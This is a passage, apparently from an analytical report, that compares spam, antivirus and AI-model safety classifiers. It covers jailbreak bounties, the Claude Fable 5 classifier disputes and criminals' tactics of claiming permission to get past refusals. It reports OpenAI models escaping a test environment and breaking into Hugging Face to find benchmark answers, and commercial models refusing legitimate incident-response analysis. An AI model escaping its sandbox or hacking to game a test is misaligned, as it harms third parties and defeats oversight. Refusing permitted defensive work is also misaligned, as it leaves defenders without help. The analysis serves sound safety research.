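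The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, less than the central estimate of the time spent attacking the prototype. The prototype's strictness probably helps explain the different outcome, although the questions and the participants also differed. Anthropic announced cash prizes only on the third day, so some of the most determined attackers may have started late.

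The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could repair them in normal use.

### A cheap screen before a costly check

Further testing showed that judging prompts and answers separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads both. This increased the filter's compute use by half, so they put a screen that uses less compute in front of it.

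In the final design, the screen is a linear probe. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

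If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the costlier classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The system refuses only if the combined score from the probe and the second classifier is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe would be a poor filter alone, but in this system its false alarms mostly just use extra computing time. Combining the scores helped because the probe's errors overlapped less with the second classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers did.

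Red-teamers tested four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack produced answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
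| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then combined score | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain, because the final design's rate is based on a single vulnerability. Testers found it after 30 hours of work in a programme that totalled 1,736 hours. If the final design were as weak as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the third, they would find one or none nearly half the time. The tests also differed in the model protected, some of the questions and the rewards.

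Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points. The drop is about a third when compared with the first design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt and measured themselves. Two of the designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

A rate of 0.05% is still 50 times Axelsson's limit for intrusion detectors. The system judges meaning and does far better than the early perplexity filters, but if one exchange in 100,000 were an attack and it caught them all, only about 2% of its refusals would be correct.

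Such a filter can also force attackers to switch to methods that make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks of the kinds that had defeated the first-generation classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Sharma and colleagues had pointed out that making a weapon takes many steps, each of which has to be right. If a task needed ten correct answers in a row and the errors were independent, the chance of success would fall from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,250 with the milder attack. However, the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

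### The release and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company reserved for a small group of partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

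Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had given the cybersecurity classifiers an unusually large "safety margin". It had them block many requests that were probably benign so that they would still catch a dangerous request disguised to look somewhat safer. This is equivalent to lowering a filter's threshold.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials with its report on the evening of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

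One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat. A formal order followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for a little over three days.

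The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure comes from testing one known technique, not from testing against attackers who adapt to the classifier.

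### What counted as a jailbreak

The first dispute began before the suspension, soon after the launch, when a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only publicly available information. It also distinguished the refusals a model learns in training, which users can often wear down, from the separate classifiers. Anthropic considered an attack a true jailbreak only if it got past the classifiers and gave meaningful help with something highly dangerous.

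Amazon's finding was harder to dismiss, because the classifiers had let through work they were set to block. Anthropic replied that this work fell within the safety margin. It found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. The result was a false negative by the classifier's settings, but not if the filter's purpose was to withhold abilities that other models lacked.

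Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the report, told Fortune that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders (Kahn, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic could block the technique with a new classifier, but only by flagging more legitimate coding, which partly supports Moussouris's view.

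After the return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of offensive task it works on
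- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak provides nothing beyond what existing tools offer, it is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have received a higher rating, but the same output today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

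Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably also be rated CJS-0. That result favours Anthropic, which proposed the criteria after the dispute. Measuring added capability is still reasonable, because a filter does little good if it withholds what an attacker can get elsewhere. But outsiders need to be able to check the comparison with other models, since the whole rating can depend on it.

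A broader definition of a jailbreak gives a different picture of the same release. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, found that 11 known ones worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The corresponding figures were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall calls 11 a minimum because the suspension cut testing short. The count is compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak can work without being universal. It also suggests that Fable 5 resists old attacks better than the Opus models, but an attacker needs only one that works.

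### What criminals typed

Criminals' records show what attackers do without a bounty. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, described prompt logs from people who had used several companies' AI coding assistants for malware, bulk email and other attacks. The users had exposed the logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

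Talos found that most of the time, users claimed they had permission to do the work, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. A rule against encoded text or a perplexity filter would therefore have caught little of this activity, since the requests were in ordinary language.

A rule against claims of permission would be no better. Professional security testers have permission and good reason to mention it, so the claim is common in benign requests. Talos's Nick Biasini told Axios that the models were "in a tough spot" because they have to support such people. Attackers can make the same claim falsely, and a filter cannot tell from the prompt's text whether it is true. A filter that judges meaning would have the same difficulty unless it could also check who was asking.

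When models did refuse, the refusal often came too late or made little difference. One user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic. The model eventually refused, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Another user got around a refusal by switching to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

The logs are a skewed sample, because careful criminals are less likely to leave theirs exposed. They also provide no evidence of how the same people would respond to a stronger filter. Someone who gets help by claiming permission has no reason to learn a harder technique, so the absence of encoding may be due to weak defences as much as limited skill.

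### Time to break and time to repair

Stronger filters take longer to break. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The institute still broke every system it tested. In Anthropic's programmes, the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for those that defeated the older design.

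These are hours of skilled work, so they don't directly measure how long a filter will last. Mason's spam rule lasted at least a year, perhaps because few spammers had reason to try to evade it. A much better filter can fail within days if hundreds of people are trying to break it.

Fixing a bypass can take longer than finding one. Amazon reported its bypass two days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic announced the new classifier 19 days after that. Negotiations with the government probably caused part of the delay, and nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 while the model was offline. Reducing the false alarms took longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a large cut in biology fallbacks on 7 August, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported fewer cybersecurity interventions in September.

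A simple model shows why repair time matters. Suppose an attacker needs *b* days to find a bypass, the operator needs *r* days to notice and repair it, and the attacker then starts again. The filter is open for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{r}{b+r}$$

Thirty hours of work is about four working days, so with a repair time *r* of 19 days, the filter would be open 83% of the time. Doubling the attacker's work to eight days would reduce this to 70%, but cutting the repair time to one day would reduce it to 20%. In practice *r* may be much longer than the repair itself, because an attacker who keeps quiet can use a bypass until the operator notices it.

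### Whose figures these are

Anthropic built the classifiers, designed most of the tests and published the results, including unfavourable ones such as the 44% refusal rate. It also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Cisco and 0DIN also have interests at stake, since Cisco sells security products and 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks.

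A bounty that finds nothing only loosely limits how many jailbreaks could exist. 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are compatible, at 95% confidence, with one for every 330 hours of similar effort, by the same calculation that gives 3/*f* for false alarms. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of them spent an hour attacking it, that would add up to hundreds of hours, although most would be less skilled than the bounty's participants.

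Participants also work towards whatever earns the reward. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports on the prototype mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points without being especially useful. The choice of questions also matters, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten and only four answered the hardest. One apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm.

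A bounty attracts only people who find its terms worthwhile. No attack in the programme for the two classifiers in sequence got detailed answers to every question. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. An attacker who expected to earn more from a jailbreak than the maximum reward of $35,000 would have had little reason to report it.

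## What false positives and false negatives cost

To use the break-even cost ratio, an operator must first decide how bad each kind of error is, and people have made very different choices. Some spam researchers treated losing a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as delivering a spam message, while Ulvila and Gaffney assumed that a missed intrusion was 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio of false-positive to false-negative harm therefore differs by a factor of about 500,000 between the two, so a filter that suits one setting can be worse than no filter in the other.

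### The weight of a lost email

In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) treated the two kinds of filtering error as unequally harmful. Their filter estimated the probability that a message was spam and blocked it only if the estimate was above 0.999. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) explained that this threshold is right if blocking one legitimate message is as bad as letting 999 spam messages through.

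Let λ be the cost of blocking a legitimate message, measured in delivered spam messages, and let *p* be the probability that a message is spam. Blocking the message has an expected cost of λ(1 − *p*), and delivering it has an expected cost of *p*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than

$$t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A threshold of 0.999 corresponds to a λ of 999. If deleting a spam message takes three seconds, that weight values a lost legitimate message at about 50 minutes of the recipient's time. Ulvila and Gaffney's costs give a λ of 1/500, so by the same formula the operator should act on anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being an attack.

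Androutsopoulos and colleagues argued that the weight on a false positive should depend on what happens to a blocked message. They considered 999 reasonable if the filter deletes it, because most users would find losing a legitimate message unacceptable. The filter could instead return the message and ask the sender to resend it to a private, unfiltered address, with a simple riddle to keep out spam programs. Resending a message is somewhat more work than deleting a spam message, so they set the weight at 9. For a recipient who doesn't mind giving senders extra work, they set it at 1.

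They tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages. Without a filter, the cost is 481 at any weight, because all the spam arrives. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Treatment of blocked mail | Weight | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned, sender's work ignored | 1 | 83 | 2 | 85 |
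| Returned, sender's work counted | 9 | 104 | 2 | 122 |
| Deleted, basic filter | 999 | 126 | 2 | 2,124 |
| Deleted, best filter | 999 | 175 | 0 | 175 |

Losing two legitimate messages out of 2,412 is a false-positive rate of only 0.08%. If each lost message counts as much as 9 missed spams, the filter still removes three-quarters of the harm done by spam. If each counts as much as 999, the filter does more than four times as much harm as having no filter.

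The best filter avoided this result only when it used exactly 300 words as features and had all the available training data. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that an operator could find such a precise setting in practice, and concluded that the filter was not safe enough to delete mail. Their test was also too small to show that the filter was safe. The best filter stopped 306 spam messages, so at a weight of 999 it would break even if it lost about one legitimate message in 8,000. Finding no errors in 2,412 legitimate messages shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true error rate is below about 1 in 800.

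One of Sahami and colleagues' tests did badly if blocking a legitimate message counts as 999 times worse than missing a spam message. The published rates imply that their filter caught about 36 of 45 spam messages and blocked three legitimate ones. With that weight, the three blocked messages count as about 3,000 missed spam messages, compared with 45 for letting all the spam through.

These weights are judgments, and attempts to measure the cost directly were crude. In 2003 a research firm estimated that false positives cost businesses $3.5 billion, mostly in time spent looking for lost messages. Techdirt's *What's The Cost Of Spam False Positives?* (2003) called the estimate "a bit questionable" because it left out several factors.

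### What spam costs and what it earns

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, well below the $50 billion that other authors often cited. They put the worldwide gross revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar it brought in. The true ratio was probably higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States while the revenue estimate covers the whole world. Rao and Reiley say the costs would have been much higher without private investment in filters.

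Spammers' revenue is small because hardly anyone buys. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They altered the network's instructions so that links in some of its messages led to harmless copies of the advertised sites, which recorded visits and attempted purchases.

Over 26 days, Storm sent 347.6 million of the altered messages advertising an online pharmacy. Receiving mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88 in total, or about $8 per million messages sent. Hiring someone else to send a million messages reportedly cost just under $80, and the pharmacy would probably have kept about half of the revenue. At that price, a spammer who hired Storm would have lost money, so Kanich and colleagues inferred that the network's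 owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves.

They also suggested that the profit margin might be thin enough to make spammers "economically susceptible to new defenses". Suppose a campaign earns $100 a day and costs $80 to run. If a new rule stops 30% of the messages that used to arrive, income falls to $70 and the campaign loses $10 a day. A rule with a false-negative rate of 70% could therefore end the campaign, even though it would look weak in a test.

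The spammer's response depends on which costs are fixed. If the $80 rises with the number of messages, sending more only increases the loss. But Kanich and colleagues guessed that Storm's main cost was the pay of two or three good programmers, which stays the same however much spam the network sends. A spammer with fixed costs could restore the original income by sending 43% more messages, if new recipients respond as often as the old ones. Storm may have been running short of new recipients, since the pharmacy campaign had only 213.8 million distinct addresses.

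The benefit of a better rule also depends on which mail provider uses it. Gmail delivered fewer than 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages to test inboxes, while many smaller mail domains appeared to have no effective protection. Most buyers probably had weak filters, so a better rule at Gmail would have reduced the spammer's sales only slightly.

Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Even for this campaign, 28 purchases is a small number, and the same underlying rate could have produced anywhere from about 19 to 40 by chance.

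The harm from a missed email also depends on what it carries. Two other Storm campaigns were designed to get people to download a program that would add their computers to the network. Kanich and colleagues substituted a harmless program, and one person ran it for every 265,000 messages in one campaign and every 178,000 in the other. These rates were more than 40 times the pharmacy's purchase rate, and each real infection would have given Storm another computer for sending spam.

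### An antivirus update that disabled computers

Antivirus software can do serious damage when it automatically acts on a false positive. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent customers an update that mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run many basic services, for a virus called Wecorl. On computers with Service Pack 3 of Windows XP, the software removed or quarantined the file. Many of those computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines in person.

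The mistake was in a signature for one virus, not in a base-rate heuristic, but an entropy rule that removed the file would have had the same consequences.

In an ordinary test on 100,000 different harmless files, flagging only svchost.exe would have given McAfee's update a false-positive rate of 0.001%. But that file was on every computer with that version of Windows, and the update reached them all at about the same time. Missed infections usually accumulate more slowly, as different people open different files. An infected computer may also keep working, as those in the Storm botnet did while sending spam, so much of the harm falls on people other than its owner.

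If a company has 10,000 identical computers and each takes half an hour to repair after a faulty update, the repairs take 5,000 hours. If cleaning up after an ordinary infection takes 10 hours, 500 missed infections would take as much work. But a single miss is worse than the faulty update if it lets in software that wipes or encrypts every machine on the network, because the company may then lose its data as well as its technicians' time.

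### Fallbacks on Claude Fable 5

A false alarm that causes a fallback can do less harm to users of AI models than one that deletes an email or disables a computer, and Anthropic considered a fallback far better than a refusal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article on independent testers' attempts to score the model, reports that fallbacks were much more common on some subjects than the launch figure of under 5% of sessions suggests.

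| Source of the tasks | Share refused or sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions, reported by Anthropic | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

These rates are compatible because each depends on how many tasks concern the subjects the classifiers cover. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines ten tests of economically useful work, most fallbacks came from science questions.

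Vals AI's results suggest how much a fallback model helps when classifiers block a question. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions. When Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, where the classifiers affected few questions, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. With fallback on, users who asked a blocked science question therefore usually still got a correct answer. Anthropic's own apps had fallback on, but developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

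The weaker model is a poorer substitute on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap is only a rough measure of what users lost.

A small independent study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safety classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

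| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

The author warns that the result applies only to the configuration tested, which Anthropic could change at any time. The 36% block rate also depends on the test's design. Half of the questions concerned biology, chemistry or medicine, and the classifiers blocked 72% of those. If such questions made up 5% of ordinary use, the overall rate would be 3.6%, in line with Anthropic's figure.

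The author also concludes that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, a more dangerous subject. With 15 questions on each subject, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The test is better evidence that the classifier made little distinction between the two subjects, as when it blocked a question about natural selection in giraffes.

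The computer security result seems to contradict the near-total refusals Vals AI found on cybersecurity, probably because the classifier flagged practical work on software but not textbook questions about it.

### Why Anthropic accepted the false alarms

Anthropic intended to block almost all biology requests. It explained in August that it had expected many false positives but considered them acceptable because misuse could be catastrophic. Its assessments had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities available nowhere else. Harmful requests can also look like ordinary research. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying toxic components of snake venom.

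The company could have held the model back until it had a more precise classifier. It estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. The early false alarms therefore resulted partly from the decision to launch sooner.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

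The announcement gives no comparable figure for misses. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm). Without detection rates for both the old and new classifiers, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came entirely from better separation of harmful and harmless requests or partly from a more lenient setting.

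Cybersecurity users had less relief. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, tells them to expect high fallback rates even though the models can assist with routine security work.

### A refusal during an investigation

The harm from those false alarms became public in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were acting autonomously and looking for the answers to a benchmark. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

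Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened. They first sent the material to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and code for exploiting software flaws. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and "refused a large part of that work". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, and ran it on their own computers.

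An attack log, like a claim of permission, looks the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it. But investigators submit logs mainly when someone has just broken into their systems, when a delay does them the most harm. Averaging the harm per false alarm over all the requests blocked in a year would hide this.

Security professionals objected. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Randolph Barr, the security chief of Cequence Security, pointed out that Hugging Face's investigators faced usage restrictions and the attacker's system did not. Diana Kelley of Noma Security accepted the need for safeguards but complained that the leading providers offered incident responders no verified way around them. Cisco Talos called the problem a "safety penalty" and advised security teams to measure how often their models refuse. In another Talos newsletter, a researcher with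 30 years in the field argued that readers should want control over their own safeguards because refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation.

Cisco Talos says the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face gives no figure for the time lost. It reports that analysis with AI took hours instead of the usual days, and that running GLM-5.2 on its own systems also kept stolen credentials from leaving them. The company recommends that other defenders have such a model ready, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face also has an interest in making this recommendation, because its business depends on people using openly available models.

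### Who pays for each error

The person who sets a filter's threshold seldom bears the full cost of either error.

| Setting | Who bears a false positive | Who bears a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Sender and recipient | Recipient |
| Antivirus | Computer's owner, and the developer of a blocked program | Computer's owner, and anyone the infected machine goes on to attack |
| AI models | User | Mostly people outside the service |

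An AI company gets complaints and loses customers when its filter raises false alarms. The victims of a missed attack may have no connection to the company, so a provider that considered only its own revenue would tend to block too little. Public pressure can lead a provider to block more. After the US government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic had a strong reason to block more coding requests.

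A false positive can also cost users money. According to its help page, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. The charge applies to blocks for biology, attempts to copy the model and some AI development work, the categories where Anthropic says false positives are rarest. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks of this kind. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

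Charging for blocked prompts makes attackers pay for the repeated attempts they rely on, but not much. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost an attacker $100. A researcher who submits a single 500,000-token prompt that is blocked by mistake would pay $5. The checks also cover files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed may trigger the block.

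### Why operators count one error and not the other

False alarms leave records because the filter logs each block and the affected user may complain. Anthropic could therefore report its fallback rate on the day of the launch. A miss usually looks like any other item the filter allowed.

Finding missed attacks by reviewing unflagged items is impractical. In the daily example, a reviewer would open about 500,000 unflagged items for each attack found, compared with about 126 flagged items. Operators therefore estimate how many attacks the filter misses from red-team tests and known attacks, which may not resemble the real attacks that get through.

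Keeping more records can help, but it has another drawback for users. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to retain all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, then declined to run its verified tests of the model because they would have put its private questions in Anthropic's records.

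Email recipients see every spam message that reaches them, but may never learn that a filter deleted a message they were expecting. An email provider that judged its filter by complaints would therefore underestimate how much legitimate mail it loses, whereas an AI company that did so would underestimate how many attacks it misses.

The more visible error tends to influence the threshold more. An AI operator that loosens a filter after each wave of complaints can watch the fallbacks decline week by week, but it may not learn of any increase in misses until one causes harm.

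### How false alarms become misses

Too many false alarms can make the people reviewing a filter's alarms stop paying attention, a problem called alarm fatigue. The filter still fires on an attack, but nobody acts, so the result is the same as a missed attack.

False alarms can cause even careful staff to miss attacks. Suppose the staff in the daily example can investigate 500 alarms a day. The rule raises about 10,080, of which 80 are true. If the staff choose at random, they examine about 5% of the alarms and find about four attacks. About 96% of attacks therefore go unnoticed, including the 20% that the rule misses.

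Suppose a stricter rule catches only 40 attacks and raises 400 false alarms. The staff can examine all 440 alerts and find all 40 attacks. They stop ten times as many attacks as with the first rule, even though the stricter rule has half the detection rate. If they had less time or trusted the alarms less, they would find even fewer attacks with the first rule. The volunteers who ran Python's package repository went further and switched off their malware checks.

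The Hugging Face intrusion shows that an attack can continue after it has set off alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on a technology company's blog, says that the alerts did not receive the severity they should have, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise, and it credits that system with eventually detecting the intrusion. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Neither account says that the staff had become tired of false alarms, which is only one possible reason for failing to act on a real alert.

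Fatigue also makes false positives more harmful. Many email providers put suspected spam in a separate folder, which does much less damage than deleting it as long as the recipient looks there. A recipient who finds one legitimate message among 10,000 spam messages will probably stop looking. Moving a message to the folder is then much like deleting it, so the appropriate weight for a false positive rises from about 9 towards 999, even though the filter's error rates have not changed.

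Refusals can have a similar effect on users of AI models. Someone whose legitimate work keeps triggering a classifier may move it to an openly available model, as Hugging Face did, or learn to reword requests so that they pass. This rewording makes benign and malicious requests harder to tell apart. If many of these users leave, the provider also can no longer see the traffic it needs to improve the filter.

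### When a rare catastrophe justifies many false alarms

Anthropic's argument for blocking nearly all biology applies the break-even ratio to a very costly miss. Suppose a classifier diverts 100 million harmless requests a year, and each diversion costs the user 10 cents in time or quality, for a total of $10 million. If a successful biological attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the classifier pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 10,000, even if its precision is close to zero and the operator never sees a true alarm.

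Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of an event that has not happened, so an operator who assumes a large enough disaster can justify any false-positive rate. Operators therefore need to consider how much protection each additional false alarm provides.

An operator deciding how strict to make a filter should compare each stricter setting with the one before it. Suppose the rule in the daily example has a stricter setting, which catches 85 attacks instead of 80 and raises 50,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. It adds 40,000 false alarms to stop five more attacks, or 8,000 for each, so an operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should keep the original setting. The stricter setting's average of about 590 false alarms per attack stopped is misleading because it includes the 80 attacks that the original setting already catches.

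By this test, Anthropic had a much better case for blocking virology than for blocking questions about giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered every question in the small independent test, so diverting them from Fable 5 kept no information from an attacker. Blocking such questions prevented harm only if attackers could disguise dangerous requests as school biology, or if the available classifier could not separate the two without missing more attacks. Anthropic had no classifier that could separate them in June, but by August it had one it judged good enough to drop most of the fallbacks.

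False alarms can also, in rare cases, do great harm. Anthropic reports that its protein designers completed parts of their work about ten times faster with the less restricted Mythos 5. If a researcher elsewhere could have found an important drug sooner with the same help, diverting that researcher's requests costs far more than 10 cents each. An estimate that includes the worst possible miss but only the average false alarm will favour blocking too much.

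## Measures that keep a rule useful for longer

An operator cannot stop attackers from adapting, but can make it harder or more expensive for them to change tactics, or repair the filter faster than they get around it. Most ways of doing this also burden legitimate users or the operator's staff.

### Keeping rules secret

The SpamAssassin project publishes its rules, even though attackers who read them can learn what to change. In *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, the developers acknowledge that some attackers, especially phishing gangs, keep track of the rules, but say that many spammers don't. Mason describes a rule matching the phrase "My Wife, Jody", which had appeared in spam since the 1990s, that was still catching new messages many years later. Spammers may also have to wait several months for an update to their mailing software before they can avoid a rule.

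Publishing a rule also lets outsiders review it. The developers say that a rule that looks excellent on a small scale often shows weaknesses once more people test it. The user who reported false alarms on mail from Traditional Chinese Windows could identify the cause because the rule was public.

Keeping a rule secret may not protect it for long. When spammers began adding text to their messages to defeat filters that share fingerprints of known spam, SpamAssassin's developers assumed that the targets were open-source filters. The documentation for a mailing program later showed that the target was AOL's secret filter of the same kind. The spammers had apparently worked out how it behaved by trial and error.

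Secrecy can keep a rule useful for longer because attackers without a copy of the filter have to test their attacks on the operator's system. This takes time and exposes them to the operator, who can count the attempts and close accounts. An attacker with a copy can test privately. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed thousands of test messages to find the words that helped them. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the company's protections against weapons-related misuse, leaves out information that could help attackers.

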